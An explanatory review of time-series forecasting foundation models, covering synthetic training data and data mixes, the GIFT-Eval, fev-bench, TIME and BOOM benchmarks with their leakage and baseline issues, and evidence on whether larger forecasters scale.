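*CauKer* (2025), which presents a synthetic data generator for models that classify time series, lists several advantages of synthetic data. It needs no collection or cleaning, its supply is unlimited, and it carries less risk of leakage (test data getting into pretraining). Synthetic series are also drawn independently, whereas one snowstorm can affect sales at many real shops. In the paper's conference version, Xie et al. (2026) report that classifiers trained on this data followed clear scaling laws from 10,000 to 10 million samples and from 1 million to 783 million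 parameters, while scaling on real datasets was irregular. This would be expected if real archives hold fewer independent examples than their size suggests, but uneven data quality could produce the same pattern, and forecasters may behave differently from classifiers.

Pretraining on synthetic data doesn't rule out every kind of overlap with test data. Ebrahim and colleagues generated new test series from nine known processes so that TimesFM-3 could not have seen them, but they warn that the model may still have trained on other series from the same families.

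### Is the generator a hand-engineered feature?

Writing a generator for synthetic series is to some extent hand-engineering. Someone decided in advance that weekly cycles and sudden breaks matter, just as the M5 winner decided that the price and the weekday did. Khwaja and colleagues call the prior "hand-crafted". But people write a generator once for all problems, rather than designing features for each one. The network also learns from real series, so it can pick up patterns that the designer never thought of.

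Sutton's examples include programs that learned Go by self-play, which also trained on artificial data. People know the rules of Go exactly, so a simulated game is a real game, but nobody knows the rules that produce bread sales. More computation brings a network trained only on synthetic series closer to the best possible forecaster for the generator that produced them, but it doesn't remove any mismatch between those series and real ones. Any such mismatch would be part of the error floor that Yu and colleagues describe.

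The choice of generator has a large effect on forecasting error. In *Mix, Don't Pick*, Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues trained small versions of Chronos and Moirai from scratch on series from 11 families of generators, with the same training budget each time. The worst generator led to as much as twice the error of the best, and the ranking of generators depended on the model being trained, so there may be no single best generator. The paper recommends mixing generators, which at least relies less on one designer's judgement.

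### Datadog's search for a mixture

The automated search that set much of Toto 2.0's design also chose its training mix. Each trial trained the 10-million-parameter test model for 30,000 steps on a different mix of five sources. The search could reduce any source to zero, and the researchers set upper limits on the smaller collections so that the model would not see the same data too many times.

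The best mix had no public data. Datadog later fine-tuned the largest model on a very different one:

| Source | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic series | 57.5% | 10% |
| Datadog telemetry, every 10 seconds | 20% | 2.5% |
| Datadog telemetry, every minute | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Datadog telemetry, every 5 minutes or more | 15% | 25% |
| Public pretraining archives | 0% | 45% |
| GIFT-Eval's own training data | 0% | 15% |

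Telemetry makes up 42.5% of the pretraining mix. Khwaja and colleagues put the public share of the fine-tuning mix at 45%, but including GIFT-Eval's training data, which is also public, raises it to 60%. Fine-tuning lasted 10,000 steps, less than 2% of the number used in pretraining.

Public data was useless at first and then made up most of the mix. One possible reason is that a new network learns less from a few dozen archives than from a generator that never repeats itself. The archives may become useful once the network knows the common shapes and has to adjust to the kind of data in the benchmark. This explanation is a guess. Khwaja and colleagues call the results unintuitive and say they reached them by experiment, not from any principle.

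The search is also weaker evidence against public data than the zero makes it seem, because its trials used a small model and a twentieth of the larger models' training steps. Data that doesn't help a small network early in training could still help a network 250 times larger later on, and the published search did not test this. Public data also influenced the result indirectly, because the search picked the mix that did best on GIFT-Eval's validation series.

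Salesforce had better results with public data. Liu and colleagues trained the same network on GIFT-Eval Pretrain alone and then on Moirai 2.0's full corpus. Relative MASE fell from 0.929 to 0.85 and relative CRPS from 0.647 to 0.58, although the full corpus had only about 28% more values. Most of the added series were blends of public data. However, the full corpus included 144,000 series from GIFT-Eval's training data, and training on the benchmark's datasets could account for some of the gain.

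Other developers use different proportions. The model in *EIDOS* (2026) draws equally on real and synthetic series, and the paper argues that training data often matters more than architecture. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released Timestral, a family of four forecasting models with 5 million to 209 million parameters. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) lists synthetic pretraining among their main ingredients. According to Le Fil IA's *Mistral AI lance Timestral, une famille de modèles de prévision* (2026), the synthetic series contain trends, seasons, noise and nonlinear links between variables. A second stage of training uses mixed data and histories four times as long.

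Timestral's largest model ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench. Toto 2.0, which led GIFT-Eval and TIME in June, was also trained mostly on synthetic series, so synthetic data can clearly supply much of what a strong forecaster needs. It is harder to tell how much the synthetic data contributed to Timestral's results, because Mistral also changed the architecture and finished training on mixed data.

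Khwaja and colleagues describe data curation in their field as "ad hoc". Developers typically combine synthetic series with a few datasets, set the proportions by hand or by search, and do no further curation. Language-model developers treat curation as a research problem of its own, and they filter for quality, remove duplicates and plan the order of training. Khwaja and colleagues attribute the gap partly to researchers still being focused on whether larger forecasters were better at all.

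*Corpus Composition Matters* compares training mixes with 75%, 50% and 25% real data, using the same two small models as Nagpal and colleagues. *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) examines which windows, each a stretch of history with the values that followed, are worth training on. A flat line from an idle server or a stretch of pure noise uses training steps but teaches the network very little. *RMISC* (2026) addresses a shortage of real data in which several related quantities were recorded together. It provides an open collection of about 200 datasets and 142 billion values. Liu and colleagues had suspected that this shortage was why Moirai gained so little from forecasting related series jointly, an ability they dropped from Moirai 2.0.

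## What the public benchmarks measure and how far to trust them

Most claims that pretrained forecasters improve with scale rest on four public benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, fev-bench, TIME and BOOM.

Each benchmark consists of many forecasting tasks, each usually a dataset plus a horizon. The builders hold back the end of every series, let each model forecast it, and divide the model's error by seasonal naive's error. All four then combine these ratios with some version of the geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios together and takes the nth root. If a model halves seasonal naive's error on one task and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their geometric mean is 1. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which would make the model look worse than the baseline.

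| Benchmark | Builder | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | Salesforce | 97 tasks from 23 datasets |
| fev-bench | Amazon | 100 tasks from 96 datasets |
| TIME | mostly academic team, two members at Datadog | 98 tasks from 50 datasets |
| BOOM | Datadog | 350 million values from Datadog's own systems |

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) contains 144,000 series from seven domains, recorded at intervals from ten seconds to a year, and keeps the last 10% of each dataset for testing. It ranks the models on every task and averages the ranks, so one odd dataset can't dominate the result. Many datasets are tested at three horizons, each a separate task, with the medium horizon ten times and the long one fifteen times the length of the short one. A model that handles one electricity dataset well can therefore rank well on several tasks, so the 97 tasks supply less independent evidence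 than their number suggests.

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) gives each dataset one horizon that a practitioner might want, such as 168 hours for energy demand. Its main addition is covariates, which GIFT-Eval leaves out. In 42 tasks these change over time, like prices or weather, and in four more they are fixed, like a shop's location. *t0* (2026), a technical report on another family of pretrained forecasters, counts 68 fev-bench tasks with covariates or several target series.

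For the TIME benchmark, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (*It's TIME*, 2026) looked for datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, such as Australian ocean sensors, Singapore car parks and US jobless claims. They chose forecast horizons to fit each application, with help from a language model. They removed series that were nearly constant or that a statistical test could not tell from pure noise, which avoids many of the ties between models on series with nothing to learn. But they also replaced values more than nine interquartile ranges from the local median, so a brief jump from 100 to 5,000 web requests would probably be treated as an error and removed.

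BOOM keeps such jumps. Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025), in *This Time is Different*, built it from 2,807 groups of related measurements, many of them flat for long stretches and then briefly extreme. A model can forecast a flat stretch with zero error, and a single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so they use a shifted version. Toto trained on data from Datadog's production systems, while BOOM's data comes from a separate staging environment, where engineers try out software before release, so the two share no records. But the two environments presumably run much of the same software, so BOOM mainly measures how well a model forecasts Datadog's kind of data, and Toto trained on far more of that than its rivals did.

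Salesforce, Amazon and Datadog all enter their own models in the benchmarks they built. The data and code are public, so anyone can check the scores, but the choice of tasks can still favor the builder's model. Amazon's Chronos-2, for instance, is one of the few pretrained models that can use covariates, which helps it on Amazon's fev-bench.

### Average rank and average error

Suppose two models forecast four datasets, with these errors relative to seasonal naive:

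| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Web traffic | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Bakery sales | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Hospital admissions | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| **Average rank** | **1.25** | **1.75** |
| **Geometric mean** | **0.87** | **0.74** |

Model A comes first on three of the four tasks, so it has a better average rank than Model B, but its lead is tiny each time. On the fourth task, hospital admissions, its error is twice B's and higher than that of the seasonal naive forecast. B is clearly ahead on the geometric mean of the errors.

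A model's average rank also depends on which other models are in the benchmark. Suppose we add three models that do worse than both A and B on the first three datasets but fall between B and A on hospital admissions. A drops to fifth on that task and its average rank becomes 2.0, while B's stays at 1.75. B now leads on rank too, although neither model's forecasts have changed.

The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) compares the company's 256-million-parameter model with the 2.5-billion-parameter Toto 2.0 on the 100 tasks of fev-bench. t0-beta had the lower error on only 46 tasks, but its error was on average 46.7% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, compared with 44.4% for Toto. It won 29 of the 42 tasks with time-varying covariates and only 17 of the other 58, so its wins were probably larger where outside information helped.

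If a larger model beats a smaller one by 1% on nearly every task, its rank is much better even though its error is almost the same. Khwaja and colleagues open the Toto 2.0 report with a chart of rank against model size, so the errors are worth checking as well.

Small leads may also be due to luck. To test for this, Shchur and colleagues repeated the same procedure 1,000 times: they drew 100 tasks at random from their own 100, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the scores. Chronos-2 kept its lead over the other models they tested. The results for TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 overlapped so much that either could have come second on a slightly different set of tasks. Resampling can't correct for a collection that leans towards one kind of data. Qiao and colleagues also found that the order of models changed when they averaged over individual variables instead of tasks.

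### Weak baselines and hidden failures

In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), the statistician Rob Hyndman, who helped devise MASE, agrees that pretrained models change how organisations produce forecasts. But he disputes that anyone has shown them to be more accurate in general.

In a 2024 article, Christoph Bergmeir checked the published results and found that the statistical baselines were often badly implemented, selectively chosen or missing. Researchers would test one untuned component of a method that had earned its reputation by combining several models, then claim to have beaten the method. The M4 competition showed that combining models matters a lot.

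Some published baseline scores look strange. Cohen and colleagues list an automatic version of exponential smoothing whose MASE on GIFT-Eval is 1.09 times that of seasonal naive, but whose CRPS is 6.3 times as high. On a small subset of BOOM, its MASE is slightly better than seasonal naive's, but its CRPS is nearly 16 times as high. The central forecasts were reasonable, so the most likely explanation is that the predicted ranges became far too wide on some series. A working forecaster would notice and fix this before using the forecasts.

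The evidence is better on fev-bench, where Shchur and colleagues included a combination of statistical methods. The combination reduced seasonal naive's quantile error by 20.7%. TiRex, a pretrained model with 35 million parameters that ignores covariates, reduced it by 42.6%, so its error was about 28% lower than the combination's. The combination crashed or ran out of time on four tasks, where it received seasonal naive's score, but four tasks are too few to explain the gap. So the criticism of baselines is right about many papers, but it probably doesn't overturn the average advantage of the best pretrained models over statistical methods. Traditional methods still match or beat these models on some tasks.

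Hyndman's other complaint is that one average over many domains can hide large differences on the kind of series a business has. Qiao and colleagues found an example on TIME. TimesFM 2.5 scored a MASE of 0.662 on one test window, which looks good, but its forecast missed the sharp spikes that were the main feature of the series. They often saw this on highly variable series, where pretrained models tend to predict something close to a flat line, and flat lines can score well. Such a forecast wouldn't help a hospital that needs to know when its beds will run out.

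Leaderboards also rarely report the cost of running a model at the volume a business needs, or how well it handles sudden changes in the data. Hyndman advises testing candidate models on one's own series by forecasting from successive past dates and comparing the results with those of a properly implemented statistical baseline.

### Leakage

Hyndman also distrusts public scores because of leakage. The evidence comes from *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), which traced how the developers of 22 published models had used 401 datasets. Only about 6% of the datasets, or roughly 24, had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models.

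Researchers found no sign that any developer had accidentally tested a model on its own training data. Comparisons between models are still a problem, because one developer's training set is often another's test set. This overlap is hard to trace. Chronos's pretraining data includes solar power output from all US states, at five-minute and hourly intervals. GIFT-Eval tests on solar output from Alabama alone, at intervals from ten minutes to a week, and Salesforce took that data from a different repository. Other collections rename a dataset or divide its values by 1,000, so a search for matching names or values will miss some copies.

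Shchur and colleagues ask developers to declare which fev-bench datasets they trained on, and replace the scores on those tasks with Chronos-Bolt's, so developers gain nothing from overlap they declare. Moirai 2.0's training data overlapped with 28 of the 100 tasks, so more than a quarter of the scores in its result are Chronos-Bolt's. But the rule doesn't count the same data at a different frequency as leakage. A model trained on five-minute solar output could forecast daily totals from the same panels and keep its own score.

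A model can also pick up information about the test period without training on any test series. Stock markets around the world fell together in early 2020, so training on the German index for that year gives a model information about roughly what happened to the American one. Meyer and colleagues measured this effect by training a small transformer ten times on each of two collections. Both contained seven stock indices and excluded the S&P 500, but one ended in 2019 and the other in 2020. The models then forecast the S&P 500 through 2020. Up to the start of May, the average error was 217 points without the 2020 data and 190 with it. Afterwards, it was about 108 for both. The data that overlapped with the test period made up less than 1% of the training set.

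Their seven indices include the Dow Jones, though, and nearly all of its companies are also in the S&P 500, so this leak was more direct than most would be. Meyer and colleagues also describe a more extreme case from Rodrigo and Ortiz, who forecast metro use in Madrid. Their error fell from 439 to 248 when the training data included bus, train and road traffic from the test period. Nobody knows how large the effect is in real foundation models, where any one shock is a much smaller part of the training data.

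### Fresh data and private data

TIME is one benchmark that addresses these worries, using datasets new to benchmarking. Qiao and colleagues found that newer versions of TimesFM, Moirai and Chronos still beat the older ones on these datasets, which suggests that progress on the older benchmarks did not come only from fitting familiar data.

However, the fresh datasets in TIME are not all recent. They include a British online shop's sales from 2009 to 2011, US commodity production mostly from the early and middle twentieth century, and Covid hospital occupancy up to 2023. Many of the series come from public websites, where any developer could already have collected them. A model that never saw the hospital data could still have trained on other series disturbed by the same waves of infection. As Shchur and colleagues point out, future models can also train on TIME itself, so it too will depend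 on developers being honest.

Datadog responded by leaving public data out of Toto 2.0's pretraining. This is a stronger protection, because the model can't have memorised the public test series. Shared shocks are also less of a concern, since the server telemetry and synthetic series it trained on have little to do with hospital beds. But Khwaja and colleagues overstate the separation when they write that the base models had never seen any of the public evaluation domains. One of GIFT-Eval's seven domains is web and cloud operations, which is Datadog's own business.

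The automated search that chose Toto 2.0's settings and training mix also used GIFT-Eval's validation data, which is the last window before the test period, from the same series. This is much less serious than training on the series, because a few dozen settings can't store 144,000 of them. It still gives Toto 2.0 an advantage over models whose developers tuned elsewhere, and it weakens the claim that the benchmark was unfamiliar. The tuning matters less for comparisons between Toto 2.0's five sizes, since they all use the same settings. It also can't fully explain Toto 2.0's results, because the three largest models took the top places on TIME when Datadog released them.

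Neither reply deals with the baselines. Qiao and colleagues compared 12 pretrained models with seasonal naive and included no tuned statistical model. Khwaja and colleagues acknowledge that classical methods still extrapolate simple signals more cleanly and are better at widening their predicted ranges as the horizon grows.

Meyer and colleagues propose letting developers train on any data and testing only on values recorded after the latest date in any model's training data. Shchur and colleagues agree that forecasting before the outcome exists would prevent leakage, but developers would have to wait months for a score, which is too slow for choosing between designs. Such a test would work well as a final check on a claim like Datadog's, provided that someone also enters a properly tuned combination of statistical models.

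## Does a bigger model forecast better?

The size of a neural network is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Language models improve with size so regularly that developers can estimate how well a large model will do before they pay to train it. They use a scaling law, a formula fitted to the errors of smaller models. The usual one is a power law:

error = (A / N)^α

In the formula error = A·N^−α, N is the number of parameters, A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the error falls. Doubling N multiplies the error by 2^−α. With α = 0.1, each doubling cuts the error by 6.7% and each tenfold increase cuts it by 21%. The formula is a straight line on logarithmic axes, which makes it tempting to extend to model sizes nobody has trained. Researchers fit the same formula to the amount of training data and to computation, which they usually estimate as six times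 the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed in training.

If Sutton is right, forecasting should have a scaling law too. But he doesn't say in his essay how steep it should be, and if it is very shallow, even a much larger model would forecast only slightly better.

### The first scaling laws

Edwards, Alvey and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models*, trained transformers with roughly 1,000 to 100 million parameters. Their 8 billion training values came from 38 sources, including sea temperatures, simulated electricity use in American buildings, share prices and recordings of birdsong. They set aside 5% of the series and tested how well each model predicted the next value from a context of 256. The error fell roughly as a power law, and their exponents imply these gains:

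| Doubling of | Fall in CRPS | Fall in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Training data | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| Computation | 1.9% | 2.1% |

These gains are small, and the squared-error column makes them look larger. Error in the original units, such as loaves or megawatts, corresponds to the square root of the squared error, so a 2.9% fall in squared error is a fall of about 1.4% in those units. Edwards and colleagues also fitted the log-likelihood, which scores the probability a model gave to the actual outcome. Its exponent for model size was 0.151, about four times the one for CRPS. But they had added 2 to this loss to keep it positive, and they note that a different constant would change the exponent.

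They also found that the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, depends on the model's size. A larger model with a badly chosen rate could lose to a smaller one. This mattered for interpreting later experiments.

In *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the pattern also holds on data from new sources. They trained models over the same range of sizes on 16.8 billion values from 39 datasets, then evaluated them on held-out parts of those datasets and on separate datasets. Error fell roughly as a power law on both. Doubling the training data cut the percentage error by about 3% on the held-out parts and about 10% on the separate datasets. The pretrained models beat exponential smoothing at every size on the held-out parts, but needed at least 3 million parameters to beat it on the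 separate datasets.

In one comparison that closely fits Sutton's essay, Moirai's specialised design did better than a plain transformer on familiar data, but the plain transformer gradually overtook it on unfamiliar data as the models grew.

Yao and colleagues recommend about 1.7 times the data for each doubling of model size, but they also say that size matters more than data. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a ratio below two implies that doubling the data cuts the error slightly more than doubling the size does.

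Both groups also removed noisy series before training. Yao and colleagues kept only series whose signal was at least 100 times as strong as the noise. No model can predict noise, so a larger model has more to learn from clean series than from noisy ones, such as a shop's daily sales of one product. Their scaling laws are therefore probably steeper than those a typical business would see.

*Time-MoE* (2024) took the approach to the billion-parameter scale and also found that errors fell with size.

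### Plateaus and reversals

Salesforce's results in November 2025 were much less encouraging. It trained Moirai 2.0 at three sizes and tested them on GIFT-Eval, with errors relative to seasonal naive:

| Parameters | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4 million | 0.728 | 0.516 |
| 87.1 million | 0.732 | 0.525 |
| 305 million | 0.743 | 0.530 |

The model with 27 times as many parameters had a 2.7% worse CRPS. Liu and colleagues at Salesforce think the smallest model already learns all it can from their training data, so larger models would need more data. The learning rate could also be to blame, since they list a single rate, 0.001, and describe no separate search for the larger models. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which matters because collecting more data is slow and expensive, while tuning a learning rate mostly takes computation.

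In March 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance described a much larger model in *Timer-S1* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026). It has 8.3 billion parameters, of which 750 million are active for any one patch. Each layer contains 32 small networks called experts, and a router picks two of them for each patch. This mixture-of-experts design lets a model store a lot without computing with all of it. Timer-S1 scored 0.693 on MASE and 0.485 on CRPS, the best results among pretrained models in the paper's GIFT-Eval comparison, though Amazon's Chronos-2, with 120 million parameters, had the same CRPS.

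Timer-S1 has a stack of main blocks that process the history, followed by extra blocks that each forecast one patch further ahead. To test the effect of size, they retrained the model with different numbers of main blocks:

| Main blocks | 1 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASE | 0.774 | 0.739 | 0.731 | 0.728 | 0.729 |
| CRPS | 0.546 | 0.524 | 0.516 | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Forecast error (MASE) falls by 4.5% between one block and eight and by another 1.5% between eight and 24, then stops falling. Increasing the number of extra forecasting blocks from 16 to 24 raised MASE from 0.728 to 0.738. Liu, Su and colleagues write that these results validate the scaling law, but they look more like evidence that the model has reached its useful size for this data and training method.

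Further training that concentrated on short-range forecasts and then lengthened the history reduced MASE from 0.728 to 0.693, about three times the gain from increasing the number of main blocks from eight to 24. Data also mattered, as the same network without its main pretraining corpus of about a trillion values had a worse MASE of 0.742.

*Revealing Scaling Paradox in Large-scale Time Series Models*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, is the most direct challenge to scaling. It covers forecasters trained from scratch and language models adapted to forecasting, at four sizes between 100 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The larger models often did no better. Only a few layers contributed much to the forecasts, and keeping just those layers, which held 21% of the parameters, improved accuracy by up to 12%.

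These experiments used at most 6 billion observations, fewer than four per parameter for the largest model. Toto 2.0's largest model processed about 2,000 values per parameter, counting repeats. A shortage of data could therefore explain much of the paradox. It is a less convincing explanation for the paper's other test, in which eight existing models with 90 million to 6 billion parameters were more accurate on more than 95% of tasks when under 30% of their layers were kept.

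### One recipe from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters

Toto 2.0, released in June 2026, is the best evidence so far that bigger models forecast better. Datadog addressed the learning-rate problem with a method from language modelling.

A unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input is about 1 and a training step moves every weight by 0.001 in the helpful direction, the output changes by 0.256 with 256 inputs and by 2.048 with 2,048. A step that suits the narrow network overshoots in the wide one. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, shrinks the step in proportion to the number of inputs, so the output changes by the same amount in both networks. The best learning rate for a small model should then also be best for a large one. Datadog used a variant called u-μP, which also keeps the stored weights at a standard scale.

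This made tuning practical, because each trial of Datadog's automated search took a few hours on the small test model, where a full-sized model would have needed days. Khwaja and colleagues then changed mainly the width and the number of layers and attention heads from one size to the next. As far as they know, nobody had used μP for forecasting before.

The results below are average CRPS ranks among the pretrained models in each benchmark, so lower is better:

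| Parameters | Layers | Training steps | GIFT-Eval rank | BOOM rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 4 | 400,000 | above 26.8 | 7.17 |
| 22 million | 6 | 400,000 | 26.8 | 5.53 |
| 313 million | 24 | 600,500 | 21.4 | 4.26 |
| 1 billion | 36 | 600,500 | 21.1 | 3.96 |
| 2.5 billion | 48 | 600,500 | 20.3 | 3.88 |

Each model beat the next smaller one on both benchmarks, which no earlier family had done so consistently. But most of the gain came at the smaller sizes. Going from 22 million to 313 million parameters, a 14-fold increase, improved the GIFT-Eval rank by 5.4 places, while the next eightfold increase improved it by 1.1. On BOOM, going from 1 billion to 2.5 billion parameters improved the rank by less than a tenth of a place.

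A small difference in rank is especially weak evidence here because the five Toto models are ranked against each other. If the three largest always finished next to each other in order of size, the 2.5-billion-parameter model would rank two places above the 313-million-parameter one, even if their errors differed by only a fraction of a percent. So the actual gap of 1.1 places doesn't require a large difference in error.

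The pattern did not fully hold on TIME. The 2.5-billion-parameter model was still the best on CRPS and on both average ranks, but the 313-million model beat the 1-billion model on both ranks and had the lowest MASE of the family. Khwaja and colleagues call this a minor inversion, which seems fair, since one swap among five sizes could easily be chance. A swap would also be unsurprising if accuracy barely improves with size at that scale.

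Training also differed by model size. The two smallest models had stopped improving by 400,000 steps, while the three larger ones were still improving and trained for about 50% longer, on 5.04 trillion values instead of 3.40 trillion. The largest gain on GIFT-Eval, between 22 million and 313 million parameters, therefore came with both a larger model and more training data. Extra steps would probably not have helped the small models much, but the experiment doesn't show how the 313-million-parameter model would have done with only 3.40 trillion values. From the smallest to the largest model, parameters grew nearly 600-fold and training computation about 890-fold.

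Size had a more visible effect on very long forecasts. On Datadog's artificial wave signals, the 4-million-parameter model gave flat or noisy forecasts once the horizon passed the 4,096 steps used in training. The 313-million-parameter model held up through 4,096 steps. The two largest models kept the pattern up to 8,192 steps, though even the 2.5-billion-parameter model lost some of the structure at that length. These signals have no noise, so a bigger model can improve forecasts more on them than on most real series.

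### A formula for the released models

Ranks can't show how much error a larger model removes. In October 2026, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, estimated this across many developers' models. They ran 21 released models on 23 tasks from GIFT-Eval, varying the context length and the horizon. They averaged the 18,768 results into 1,070 points and fitted this formula:

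log R = 0.966 + 0.0429 log H − 0.362 log L − 0.00185 log N log L + 0.0222 (log L)²

R is the model's MASE divided by seasonal naive's, H is the horizon, L is the context length and N is the number of parameters in millions. The logarithms are natural. N appears only once, multiplied by log L, so a larger model gains more when it has a longer history. The other terms in L describe how the benefit of a longer history fades.

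For a fixed context length L, error in the formula falls as a power of model size, with exponent −0.001846 × ln L. At 4,096 steps the exponent is −0.0154, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the error by about 1%. The largest Toto 2.0 model has 593 times as many parameters as the smallest, which by the same formula cuts the error by about 9%.

For a horizon of 192 steps, the formula gives an error of 0.737 for the smallest Toto model (4 million parameters) and 0.668 for the largest (2.5 billion). If seasonal naive's forecasts of a power grid's load missed by 100 megawatts on average, the smallest model would miss by about 74 and the largest by about 67. With only 512 steps of history, the same 593-fold increase in parameters would cut the error by 7%.

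Moving from the small model to the large one reduces error much less than moving from seasonal naive to the smallest model, which removes 26 of the 100 megawatts. The seven megawatts gained from the larger model could still be worth a lot to a grid operator.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. Dai and colleagues recalculated the formula on 1,000 random resamples of their datasets, and their 95% interval for the size coefficient implies an error reduction of about 5% to 16% across the Toto family. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but the amount could easily be half or nearly double the central estimate.

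The most interesting test was to remove all five Toto 2.0 models, refit the formula to the other 16, and predict how Toto's error changes with size. Averaged over five horizons, the predictions were off by 1.09% at a context length of 2,048 and 1.50% at 4,096. This is impressive because only three families with more than one size remained in the data, and none had a model above 311 million parameters.

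But a nearly flat line is easy to predict. If Toto's error falls by 9% from the smallest model to the largest, a flat line at the best possible height would miss the five averages by about 3%. The formula does better, but by a modest margin in absolute terms. For individual combinations of size, horizon and context length, the formula's average error was 11.53%.

Dai and colleagues also tried leaving size out of the formula. On the held-out Toto results, the average error was 11.84% without size and 11.53% with it. On the main set of 1,070 points, it was 9.96% without size and 10.13% with it. They found no reliable difference between the two versions. Bigger models do seem to be better on average, but design, training data and the task affect a model's error so much more that knowing its size hardly helps to predict its error.

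The formula has no term for training data or computation. Developers often train their larger models on more data, as Datadog did, so the size coefficient probably includes some of that benefit. A developer who doubled a model's size and changed nothing else might gain less than 1%.

### A power law with a floor

A pure power law can't be right for forecasting in the long run, because it predicts that error falls to zero if the model is big enough. Some of tomorrow's sales depend on events that have left no trace in the past values, and no number of parameters can recover them. Researchers often add a floor for this reason, like the one in Yu and colleagues' two-term law:

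error = F + (A / N)^α

F is the irreducible error. The rest is reducible, and only this part follows a power law.

A floor is hard to spot over a limited range of sizes. The table below compares two made-up curves that both fall from 0.740 at 4 million parameters to 0.670 at 2.5 billion. One is a pure power law with an exponent of 0.0154. The other has a floor at 0.658, and the part above the floor follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3.

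| Parameters | Pure power law | Power law with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 100 million | 0.704 | 0.689 |
| 2.5 billion | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.607 | 0.660 |

Between the endpoints, the curves differ by only about 2%, so it would be hard to tell them apart with measurements as scattered as those of Dai and colleagues. Beyond the endpoints, they lead to opposite conclusions about whether to keep increasing model size. On the pure power law, another 600-fold increase in size cuts the error by a further 9%. On the curve with a floor, it cuts the error by 1.5%, because the 2.5-billion-parameter model has already removed 85% of the reducible error.

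Even if error follows a pure power law with an exponent of 0.0154, halving the error would take 65 doublings, or about 37 billion billion times as many parameters.

Whether the flat results at the largest sizes count as a failure of scaling depends on the error floor. If the second curve is closer to the truth, Toto's larger models are doing well, and the results are flat because there is not much left to learn from these histories. If the first is closer, developers still have a lot of error to remove, and making models bigger removes it slowly. Nobody knows the floor for GIFT-Eval. One could estimate a floor for artificial series, because the program that generates them also supplies the best possible forecast, but no such forecast is available for real sales records.

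### The comparison with vision

Vision researchers have also found scaling laws with floors. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) fitted a constant plus a power law to the cross-entropy loss of networks that generate images. Chronos uses the same loss. Google's *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters, and its curve for the share of ImageNet photographs they got wrong also needed a floor.

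Larger models brought much bigger gains in image classification than in forecasting. Google's original Vision Transformer paper of 2020 compared models with 307 million and 632 million parameters, both pretrained on the same 300 million images. The smaller model misclassified 12.2% of the ImageNet test photographs and the larger one 11.5%. That is about 6% fewer errors for one doubling in size, though the larger model also used slightly smaller patches, which may account for some of the difference. For forecasting, the formula of Dai and colleagues gives a reduction of about 1% per doubling. The 2-billion-parameter image classifier of 2021, which learned from about 3 billion images, got under 10% wrong.

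These percentages don't measure the same thing, however. Apart from mislabelled or ambiguous photographs, a person could correct most of an image classifier's errors by looking at the picture, so nearly all of the 12% is reducible. A forecasting error of 0.67 relative to seasonal naive could be mostly irreducible. On the made-up curve with a floor, the total error falls by 9% while the reducible part falls by 85%. Scale may therefore have removed nearly as large a share of the reducible error in forecasting as in vision, but the evidence is too thin to say whether it has.

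Comparisons among forecasting studies have a similar problem. An exponent from one study can't be carried over to another because they measure performance differently. Edwards and colleagues scored the prediction of a single next value, Yao and colleagues used percentage errors, Datadog emphasised ranks, and Dai and colleagues divided by a baseline's error, which itself changes with the horizon.

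Henighan and colleagues also fine-tuned their image generators to classify photographs, and the classification error kept falling with model size even after the generation loss had levelled off. The larger networks had learned something useful that barely affected the generation loss. In forecasting, the training loss and the benchmark score measure almost the same thing, so a plateau in one usually means a plateau in the other. Larger forecasters might still be better at a different task, such as detecting faults, but the scaling studies so far have not tested this.

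### Is scaling still a research question?

Khwaja and colleagues write that scaling is "no longer a research question but a tool", and compare Toto 2.0 to GPT-2, the 2019 language model that showed what larger models could do. Their results are good evidence for the narrower claim that, with careful tuning, one recipe can produce larger models that forecast better on average. This makes it likely that some earlier failures, perhaps including Moirai 2.0's, came from poor tuning or too little data.

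There is weaker evidence that increasing model size gives other developers predictable gains. Toto 2.0 is a single model family from Datadog, which has an unusually large supply of its own data. Within months, Mistral's Timestral had overtaken it with at most 209 million parameters. The 22-million-parameter Toto 2.0 also matches or beats the first Toto, which had 151 million, so a better recipe helped at least as much as a roughly sevenfold increase in size would have.

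Some studies still find that larger models do worse on particular kinds of data. *TailDART* (November 2026), a paper on financial series, found the lowest validation loss at 2.6 million parameters and a clearly worse one at 10 million. It notes that the larger models may have been less well tuned, and that better tuning could change the best size. Edwards and colleagues identified this ambiguity in 2024, and u-μP was supposed to remove it. Financial returns are also close to unpredictable, so the best size for them may be a poor guide to the best size for electricity or web traffic.

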